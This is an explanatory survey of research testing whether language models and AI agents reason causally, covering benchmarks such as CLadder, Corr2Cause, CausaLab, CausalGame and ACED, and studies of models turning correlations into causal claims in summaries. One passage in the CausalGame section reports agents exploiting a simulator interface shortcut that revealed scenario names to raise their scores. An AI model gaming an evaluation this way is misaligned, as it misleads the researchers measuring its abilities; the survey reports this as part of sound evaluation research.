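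Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned such patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. As evidence, they report that deleting the causal graph and the background from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was also very sensitive to wording. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy from 100% to about zero.

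The scores by question type don't fit this explanation well. Collider-bias questions follow about the simplest pattern there is, yet GPT-5.6 Sol missed three in ten of them even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest did no better than guessing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without. Step-by-step calculation explains that gain better than a memorised cue does. The models may have scored above chance on incomplete questions only by guessing from the story, since many of CLadder's everyday stories have effects in a predictable direction.

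The strongest models can therefore probably do much of the calculation, but others are less reliable. On CLadder's intervention questions, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an answer based on association 31.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 47.6% of the time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that CLadder does not test whether a model can judge if the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion. So even a perfect score would leave out this step, which matters in practice.

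Clarke and colleagues also report that every GPT model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that CounterBench's creators found near-random performance too. The skill may not transfer between benchmarks, or the prompts or answer key may be faulty. It would be strange for GPT-5.5 to get 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right and do no better than GPT-3.5 on CounterBench, especially when the random forest scored 79.1%, so someone should check the prompts and answer key before anyone relies on these results.

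### Inferring causes from correlations

Corr2Cause withholds the graph and asks what a list of correlations implies about it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, generated more than 200,000 items from graphs with two to six variables. A simple item in their format would be:

*In a closed system of three variables, A correlates with C, and B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?*

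Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. It follows that A directly causes C. If A caused C and C caused B, then A and B would correlate. They would also correlate if the chain ran the other way, or if C caused both. The only remaining graph has arrows from A and B into C. Now suppose instead that A and B do correlate, but become independent among cases with the same value of C. Then the first three graphs fit and the fourth doesn't. A directly causes C in only one of those three, so the claim no longer follows. Both arguments assume that no hidden variables exist and that no independence is a coincidence.

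The seventeen models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Fewer than one claim in five is valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 81% of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists F1 scores of 20 for random guessing, 29 for GPT-4, 65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Splitting the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard causal discovery algorithm, raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 80 and o3-mini's to 84.

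Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the prompt, because even the single-prompt version for the newer models included the algorithm's steps. The scores show that these models can follow a known procedure when given a clean and complete list of facts. Scientists' data don't come with a full list of independences or a guarantee that no variables are hidden. Training on the benchmark can also produce a high score without a general skill. The F1 score of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, fell from 95 to 55 when researchers paraphrased the questions.

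Published comparisons lag behind the latest models. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) still cites GPT-4's score of 29 on Corr2Cause to show how hard the benchmark is for large proprietary models, although o3-mini had scored more than twice as high a year earlier.

Low scores can also be misleading. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined Qwen-14B with a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal numbers. The paper found that the model can encode the right causal direction and still fail to express it in a yes-or-no answer.

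### Comparing models with people

Psychologists have their own tests of causal judgement, some with human results for comparison. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses a collider, a structure in which two independent causes share an effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The prompt states which of these are present and asks how likely another one is, from 0 to 100.

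The main pattern to look for is "explaining away". Suppose an effect has two possible causes, each independently present half the time, and either one is enough to produce it. If the effect occurs, the chance that the first cause is present rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A good reasoner who then learns that the second cause is present should lower that chance back to 1/2, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Someone who reasons only by association would raise it instead.

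GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the 48 human participants. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating one cause as evidence for the other. People also made this mistake when they knew nothing about the effect, and Claude 3 Opus made it least. Dettki and colleagues then fitted a causal model to each set of answers. The answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus matched their fitted models more closely than people's answers did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 against 0.78. Because the strengths of the causes were fitted to the answers, these correlations measure how coherent the judgements were and are little evidence of whether each number was right.

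Models have more trouble reporting that there is no causal relationship. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* with 1,000 medical scenarios. Each scenario lists 20 to 100 patients one by one, showing whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. The recovery rate is always the same with and without the treatment, such as 40% in both groups. The model rates the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

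| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Medical knowledge doesn't explain these ratings, because they were no lower for invented diseases and drugs. An average of 76 is too high even if zero is too strict a standard, which it may be, since equal recovery rates among 20 patients don't rule out a modest effect. It is also too high to be explained by the models avoiding the extremes of the numerical scale, as they may do. Carro and colleagues didn't test people, but people make the same kind of error in similar experiments.

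Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which GPT models often identified causal links between events that had none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated.

### Either cause, or both together

The blicket detector is a machine that lights up when objects called "blickets" are placed on it. Under one rule, it lights up if any blicket is on it. Under the other, it lights up only if all of them are. The two rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine, but different equations. If the machine stays off with A alone and with B alone but lights up with both, then both are needed.

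GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. GPT-4o, DeepSeek's models and several others moved objects on and off the machine, then said which were blickets. They did worse when the machine required both blickets than when either one was enough, and worse still with eight objects instead of four. A program that always chose the most informative test solved the game under either rule, so the necessary evidence was available.

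Poor experiments explain only some of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues gave four of the models the results of that program's tests, which were enough to determine the answer. All four improved under the "both needed" rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model was close to perfect. In another test, most models favoured "either is enough" even after seeing evidence for the other rule. Human adults do this too, whereas four-year-olds follow the evidence more readily.

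In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests on four objects, two of which were blickets. The table shows how many found both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
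| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 beat the average adult under both rules. When both blickets were needed, its successful runs took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the "top" humans when both blickets were needed, but no model could have beaten that group because it included only people with perfect accuracy. The model results are also weaker evidence than 24 independent trials would be, because the trials repeat six arrangements four times each, with the models' randomness turned down.

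Choosing the tests helped people. When both blickets were needed, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. Only 12% succeeded in a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, choosing tests may be harder than interpreting the results. It inferred the answer well from ideal evidence but solved only a third of the "both needed" trials when it had to collect its own evidence, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

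### Direct and indirect causes

Suppose exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. Exposure causes the positive test only through infection, so if a vaccine kept exposed people from becoming infected, exposure would no longer lead to positive tests. An explanation with an arrow straight from exposure to the test includes a real cause but wrongly implies that exposure would still lead to positive tests.

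Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, measured how often models make this mistake. They took pairs of variables from six published causal graphs, on subjects such as liver disease, COVID and coal processing, and asked twelve open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families whether one variable directly causes the other. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers pairs for which the right answer was no.

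| Relation in the published graph | Models answered "yes" | Share of those errors with confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B only indirectly | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair with no direct link | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models answered yes too often, especially when the two variables had some causal connection. So they detect that variables are related, but often get the kind of relation wrong. Their stated confidence is little help in spotting these errors. Kumar and colleagues also gave four of the models three choices (A causes B, B causes A, or no direct link), but this didn't reliably help. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, Llama 3.3 70B chose a causal direction for 91% of the pairs that had no direct link.

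Some of the errors may be disagreements about how much detail the graph should include. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, so an expert who left out infection would draw an arrow from exposure straight to the test. This doesn't explain the reversed links, where the model swaps cause and effect.

Agreement between differently worded prompts was a somewhat better guide to correctness than the models' stated confidence. For the larger models, the share of correct links rose from 25% to 33% when Kumar and colleagues kept only links supported by at least four of five prompts. They tested no closed frontier models, so these error rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

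A yes-or-no question about one causal link also can't show whether a whole explanation is coherent. To check this, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asks models open-ended what-if questions and converts each written answer into a graph of events, states and mechanisms, so that a grader can look for missing links between the changed condition and the predicted outcome.

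## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the mechanism?

Accurate prediction shows that a model has learned whatever the prediction required, which can be much less than the mechanism. Johannes Kepler could forecast the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but he could not explain those shapes. Isaac Newton later derived them from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other kinds of motion. Researchers test models by building simulated worlds with known mechanisms and scoring a model's predictions separately from its understanding of the mechanism. The two scores often differ, sometimes because of a real gap in what the model has learned and sometimes because the mechanism score covers facts that the prediction never needed.

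### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had one sun and up to ten planets, and the training data gave only their positions at regular intervals. The network learned to predict the next position, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

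In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of a solar system, and the state determines what happens next. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relies on this state when it learns something new. Their "inductive bias probe" looks only at behaviour, unlike the probes that read a model's activations. It has five steps:

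1. Make 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. The inputs are orbits, and the output is a number calculated from the state by a simple formula, which differs from one data set to the next.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means training it a little further on those examples.
3. Collect every copy's predictions for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how close the predictions for one are to the predictions for the other.
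5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state, and compare the results.

Many formulas can fit a hundred examples, so the probe checks which orbits get similar predictions from the network, rather than whether each prediction is right. A simple formula based on the state gives nearly the same output for two orbits in nearly the same state, and the oracle's predictions for such orbits are close. The transformer often gave different predictions for orbits in similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

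Vafa and colleagues also examined what force law the network's behaviour implied. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of this force, then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned a different law for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The details of these formulas mean little, because the search always returns some formula, but the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

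The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because a planet's orbit is almost independent of its own mass when the sun is far heavier. A network could therefore predict such orbits perfectly without learning the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires and the oracle had from the start. Two further results answer most of this objection. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do carry information about both masses. Its force predictions fitted F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. The researchers also tested the original network on our solar system, rescaling the forces within each orbit so that the masses dropped out, and it still predicted the forces poorly.

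A rule about ellipses would predict these orbits as well as a law of gravity would, so the training did not require the network to represent forces. Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn what helps them predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had still learned something useful about the board. After a little further training, one of them, a transformer, judged which colour had more tiles with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same design without the earlier training on moves.

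Large language models have an advantage here because their training data covers Newton's law of gravity. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets, with 450 positions for each and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. The three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Building physics into the model has worked better. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier neural network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design and recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

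### A laboratory with a hidden causal model

An orbit network cannot write down its theory, but a language model can. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, made models state a mechanism as well as a prediction. For every episode, a program draws a random SCM with three to seven variables. One is the resonance frequency of a crystal, and the others are properties such as temperature and conductivity. The arrows and coefficients are arbitrary, so knowledge of real crystals does not help. Two of the hidden equations might be:

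conductivity = 5 + 0.5 × temperature
frequency = 10 + 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity

The agent receives some records of earlier measurements and has access to two crystals that obey the same equations. On the "manipulator" crystal, it can change one property at a time and see how the others and the frequency respond. On the "reactor" crystal, it can read every property except the frequency, which it has to predict. The crystals start with different property values, so the agent can't copy a frequency from an earlier measurement.

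These interventions are weaker than Pearl's do-operator. If the agent sets conductivity to 40, the program replaces the 5 in the conductivity equation with 40 but keeps the contribution from temperature. The operation do(conductivity = 40) would remove that contribution.

At each step, the agent records its notes, data, next experiment and current hypothesis in a log. The hypothesis consists of a list of arrows, an equation for the frequency and its coefficients. Another program compares the hypothesis with the hidden SCM.

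Yang and colleagues score the arrows with F1, the same measure as in Corr2Cause. Here precision is the share of the logged arrows that are in the SCM, and recall is the share of the SCM's arrows that the agent logged. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an SCM has nine arrows and an agent logs three, all correct, the agent's precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. The table shows results for GPT-5.2-high on six-variable graphs.

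| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1, all arrows | F1, arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.471 | 1.000 |
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.990 | 0.316 | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| 5 observations, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.957 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.311 | 0.379 |

Yang and colleagues take the contrast between 92% and 0.471 as evidence that a model can predict well without recovering the mechanism. The last column supports a weaker conclusion. With 20 observations, GPT-5.2-high found all the direct causes of the frequency, gave them the right coefficients and added no false arrows. It missed only arrows between the other properties, which it doesn't need to predict the frequency because it can read those properties off the reactor crystal. These missing arrows account for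 all of the shortfall in F1 in this run. Leaving them out may even have been right, because observations alone may not show which property affects which.

The missing arrows matter when someone changes the crystal. In the example equations, raising the temperature by 10 raises the frequency by 35, 20 directly and 15 through conductivity. An agent that knew only the frequency equation would have a correct but incomplete explanation, and would wrongly expect heating the crystal by 10 to raise the frequency by only 20.

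Adding 20 interventions to the five observations raised the F1 for all arrows from 0.47 to 0.80 but lowered the share of correct predictions from 90% to 80%. Each setting had at most 50 episodes, so the drop in correct predictions was five episodes or fewer and could be due to chance.

With interventions alone, GPT-5.2-high predicted 82% of the frequencies correctly, although its logged hypotheses had an F1 of only 0.38 even for the arrows into frequency. A wrong equation would rarely produce the right frequency for a new crystal, so the model probably used an equation that it didn't log. CausaLab allows this because it doesn't require the prediction to come from the logged hypothesis, whereas a system that executes the model's stated equation would. A poor hypothesis in the log is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked a good one.

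Weaker models had clearer problems. On graphs with four variables, GPT-5-mini predicted 48% of frequencies correctly when the equations were linear and 24% when they were quadratic. With quadratic equations, it could still identify most of the causes of frequency but was much worse at identifying how they affected it. Its F1 for the arrows into frequency fell only from 0.81 to 0.74, while its F1 for the coefficients fell from 0.59 to 0.25. It also tended to stop too early, leaving about half of its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs. In failed runs, its final hypothesis often contradicted data it had already collected. Telling it to check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

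### Repairing an organism without diagnosing it

A successful intervention seems better evidence of causal understanding than a successful forecast. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated organisms. Each has 20 genes with invented names, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. An agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or switches on signals. It must name the fault before trying a repair, so that its result cannot influence the diagnosis.

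Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms in the main comparison but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because genes affect one another in chains. If a faulty gene makes a second gene overactive, blocking the second can restore the trait without correcting the fault. The first two columns of scores in the table cover those 20 organisms, and the other two cover a later test in which the models chose between two possible faults in 43 organisms.

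| Model | Repair | Diagnosis | Right fault chosen, predictions supplied | Right fault chosen, predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% | 100% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% | 88% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% | 95% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% | 95% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 8% | 98% | 74% |

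The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 organisms. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's diagnosis score, for example, runs from 31% to 79%. But all seven models scored higher on repair than on diagnosis.

Gogleva and colleagues then tried to find which step went wrong, using 420 sessions on 60 organisms. Audits of working research agents have also found neglected evidence, but they can't trace the failure this closely because nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases. Running too few experiments was not the cause, since sessions with more experiments than the model typically ran ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for those with fewer.

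A lack of available evidence was not the main cause either. The researchers simulated every possible fault under every experiment the agents could have run. In 53 of the 60 organisms, either only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms or some experiment could rule out each rival. On the organisms with rivals that an experiment could rule out, 91% of sessions included at least one result that separated the true fault from a rival, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis.

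The models could interpret such a result when they were told what each possible fault predicted. Gogleva and colleagues showed them two possible faults, the trait value each predicted, and the value an experiment had produced. All seven models chose the right fault at least 97% of the time. They did almost as well with a complete log of about 22 experiments that included both faults' predictions for each experiment. When the researchers withheld the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

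Suppose either gene 12 or gene 8 is stuck on, and blocking gene 3 brings growth to 0.6. To tell from this result which gene is faulty, someone must work out that growth would be 0.6 if gene 12 were stuck on and 0.8 if gene 8 were. Deriving those two numbers was the step that failed. It requires a causal model of the organism, because each number is a prediction of what would happen if a particular gene were faulty and another were blocked.

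It isn't clear how well anyone could diagnose the faults. The researchers calculated the predictions from the true network, whereas the models had to infer the network from a couple of dozen experiments without being given the equation that governs it. An experiment that distinguishes two faults for someone who knows the network may be of little help to someone who doesn't, so 53 out of 60 organisms probably overstates how many an agent could diagnose. Gogleva and colleagues also wrote a simple program that was given the form of the equation and tested every gene systematically. It predicted the outcomes of new experiments with 93% accuracy but scored 10% on diagnosis.

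The test with the log had other weaknesses. It limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for calculation. Qwen 3.5 also did better when it had to name the fault unaided (77%) than when it chose between two (53%), although choosing should be easier. The broad result is more secure, because all seven models lost accuracy without the predictions, and the same happened with a second set of logs.

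Agents diagnosed the faulty gene or signal correctly 71% of the time when they had pushed it both up and down, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, but agents may also test a gene more thoroughly once they suspect it.

### Designs and fixes that work for unknown reasons

In Gogleva's organisms, a repair could succeed by compensating for the fault. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the data are misleading. An agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts. It tests designs on up to 200 drones, then submits one for a fleet of 1,000 with a short report explaining the choice. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna attracts the enemy, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets storms break it. The agent can inspect only the drones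 that return, most of which have damaged antennas, so it could easily conclude, wrongly, that antennas need more protection.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, with an average survival rate of 68%. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), a summary from the university that led the work, puts the winning threshold at 75%, and the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. The explanations were worse than the designs. Three language models graded the reports, and roughly nine in ten sessions scored zero on each causal reasoning criterion. Two sessions produced near-optimal designs in scenarios where hidden electromagnetic interference destroyed the drones, but both scored zero on causal reasoning.

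The graders agreed only moderately on these criteria, and a short report may omit something the model had worked out. But the agents' design choices suggest the same lack of understanding. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, an agent tried a design with little antenna protection and later submitted one with much more. Opus 4.5 did this in one session after its lightly protected design had reached 70% survival. An agent that understood why that design worked would have had no reason to return to heavier protection.

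CausalGame also provides some evidence that understanding improves results. Among sessions where 75% to 85% of the test drones survived, those with a correct causal explanation had a survival rate 3.0 percentage points higher in the final fleet than in testing. In the other sessions, the rate was 4.5 points lower, probably because some of their success in the small tests had been luck. In early runs, agents also found a shortcut in the simulator's interface, which revealed the name of the scenario and sometimes, through it, the trap. Sessions whose reports mentioned that name had survival rates 18.5 points higher on average than comparable runs done after the researchers hid it. The main results come from runs after this fix.

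*ACED*, by a different group (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on failing production systems, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments. Its recommended fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. *ACED* separately checks the agent's causal account, which must identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the correlated signals that are irrelevant, and the direction in which each useful control works.

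A working fix seems to be weak evidence that an agent has understood the system. GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% of the systems, and both fixed and correctly explained 43%. In its first run, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 39% and did both for only 17%. Across all twelve models, a little over half of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested the highest ones. It fixed nearly as many systems as GPT-6 Astra but did not explain the mechanism well.

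### Budget, prompting and newer models

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find mechanisms when they have more resources. An agent must identify the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments. The variables have random names, and the agent succeeds only if it finds exactly the right set of causes. With 125 times the starting budget, one agent's success rate rose from 17% to 78%.

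With the larger budget, the amount of testing the agent did changed more than its method. To show that a variable is a direct cause, an experiment can vary it while holding the other variables fixed. Otherwise an indirect cause will look direct, as exposure to a virus does when nobody controls for infection. The agent ran no such experiments until it had the largest budget, and even then it ran one in only 15% of episodes. At the starting budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. At the largest, only 16 errors remained, and 81% of them concerned variables it had tested without proper controls.

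An agent can succeed on this benchmark without controlled experiments or lucky guesses. Every variable is visible, so it can find direct causes by a regression that adjusts for the right variables. With four basic statistical tools, the agent succeeded more often at the starting budget than it did without them at 125 times that budget. But the regression would fail if an important common cause were hidden, as one often is in real research. In a separate series with nonlinear effects, larger budgets did lead to more controlled experiments.

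Instructions also helped. A written five-step procedure led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. Their success rates with it were 87%, 73% and 40%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at using a well-designed experiment than at noticing a badly designed one. It found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it controlled results, and in 9 of 15 when they gave it uncontrolled ones.

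Some failures in other benchmarks also depend on the test conditions. In ACED, an agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained 41% of the systems in its first run under this setup, and showing it the whole history raised that share to 56%. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's share by 13 percentage points. Results also vary by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems.

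Evidence is mixed on whether newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score suggests that the newest models can find direct causes when every variable is visible. In CausalGame, more computation did not help GPT-5.5, which averaged 66.8% survival, 67.8% at its high reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse than the older Opus 4.5. But CausalGame has no published results for the GPT-6 models. Gogleva and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may have less trouble deriving rival predictions.

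Even the newest models did badly on two kinds of system in ACED, and no model fixed more than 6% of either kind. One kind has two independent causes that both need fixing, and the other needs both a treatment applied to only one subgroup and a fix for a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right subgroup treatment in three episodes but left out the other fix each time. The pass mark somewhat understates performance on these systems, because an agent that finds only one of the two causes gets no credit. Even so, an agent that stops at the first cause it finds would also give an incomplete explanation.

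Even with better models, a successful outcome will have more than one possible explanation. An organism may be repaired because the model diagnosed the fault correctly or may only seem repaired because something else is masking the fault, and a model can give the correct frequency whether it has learned one equation or all of them. An evaluator can learn more by asking about the effects of interventions that the task didn't require, such as how heating the crystal affects its conductivity. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect this to work, since an agent that chooses well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned the information in a causal model.

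## Do AI systems' scientific conclusions follow from the evidence they cite?

In published tests, AI systems' scientific conclusions often do not follow from the evidence they cite. Language models that summarise research tend to report correlations as causes, and agents that do research often reach a conclusion without using results they have already collected. Outside simulated worlds, readers can't check a conclusion against a known mechanism, so they have to judge it by the evidence offered for it. A model can also reproduce a true conclusion from its training and present the data as the reason, in which case the explanation is unfaithful even though the conclusion is correct.

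The simplest failure is a citation that does not support its sentence. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, note that models invent fewer references once they can search the web. The remaining faulty citations point to real sources on the right topic that don't support the specific claim. They estimate that roughly a quarter to a half of citations from current models with web search have this problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) likewise found that several leading agents frequently wrote oversimplified conclusions that their cited evidence did not support, partly because they did not engage enough with the documents they cited.

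### Correlations that become causes

A cross-sectional study measures its subjects once, without intervening. If it finds that heavier users of social media are more anxious, that correlation alone doesn't show that social media makes people anxious.

Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how often cross-sectional social science articles use causal language, in a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an account from the researchers' own Annenberg School for Communication, puts the share at 46%. The site Silicon Canals reports that the team classified the titles and abstracts of 194,631 articles, and that the rate rose from about 20% before 2000 to over 60% by 2024. A model that summarises this literature therefore often starts from text that overstates its findings.

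The team then gave 28 real abstracts, in several versions, to American adults with university degrees and to GPT-4.1. The table shows how many of their summaries made causal claims, according to Silicon Canals.

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, with a note that the study can't establish causality | 64.2% | 41.7% |
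| Original, with the note and feedback labelled "AI" | 59.4% | 30.3% |

GPT-4.1 made causal claims about nine in ten abstracts that contained none. Some of these may be classifier errors, since the classifier also found causal claims in half of the human summaries of the same text. The effect of the note is harder to attribute to the classifier, because the note more than halved GPT-4.1's rate although the abstract was unchanged. The note had no statistically significant effect on the human summaries. The researchers caution that the two experiments were designed for different questions and can't be used to rank machines against people.

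A follow-up tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking for plain language, or for the real-world significance of the findings, made every model's summaries more causal than the abstracts. Asking for caution reduced causal claims in every model except GPT-4.1 and brought the average down to 5.0%. Much of the overstatement therefore seems to be default behavior that users can prevent by asking for caution. But the readers who tend to ask for plain language are also the least likely to notice the overstatement.

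A rate of 5% does not show that the models can judge evidence. If all the articles were cross-sectional, as in the rest of the study, a model that hedged every claim would get a perfect score. A fuller test would also include randomised trials, whose summaries should make causal claims.

Giving a model the whole paper may not help much either. In the follow-up, summaries of full texts were about as causal as summaries of abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections, so reading only abstracts could make a model overconfident. The Pennsylvania study covered social science, so the two results are compatible.

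Earlier tests found a milder problem. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested whether GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro presented correlations as causes in headlines. In a similar headline test, Carro and colleagues reported exaggeration in 17.5% of cases, compared with 22% in press releases written by people. But GPT-4o mini wrote slightly more causal headlines when the abstract included a warning that correlation does not imply causation than when it included a hint of a cause.

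Summaries can also overstate how widely a result applies. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. They warn that a model may omit details that limit a study's conclusions. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania page from the group behind the causal-language study, reports that models can also describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs.

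### Results that agents collect and don't use

An agent that runs its own experiments doesn't depend on someone else's wording, but it can still ignore its results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, mostly require following a procedure, while others, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, require forming and testing hypotheses.

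The findings about reasoning come from a sample of these runs, which the paper's appendix puts at 626. In all of them, the agent wrote down its reasoning between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the models tested, turned each trace into a graph in two passes:

1. It labelled parts of the trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. Every tool output counted as evidence.
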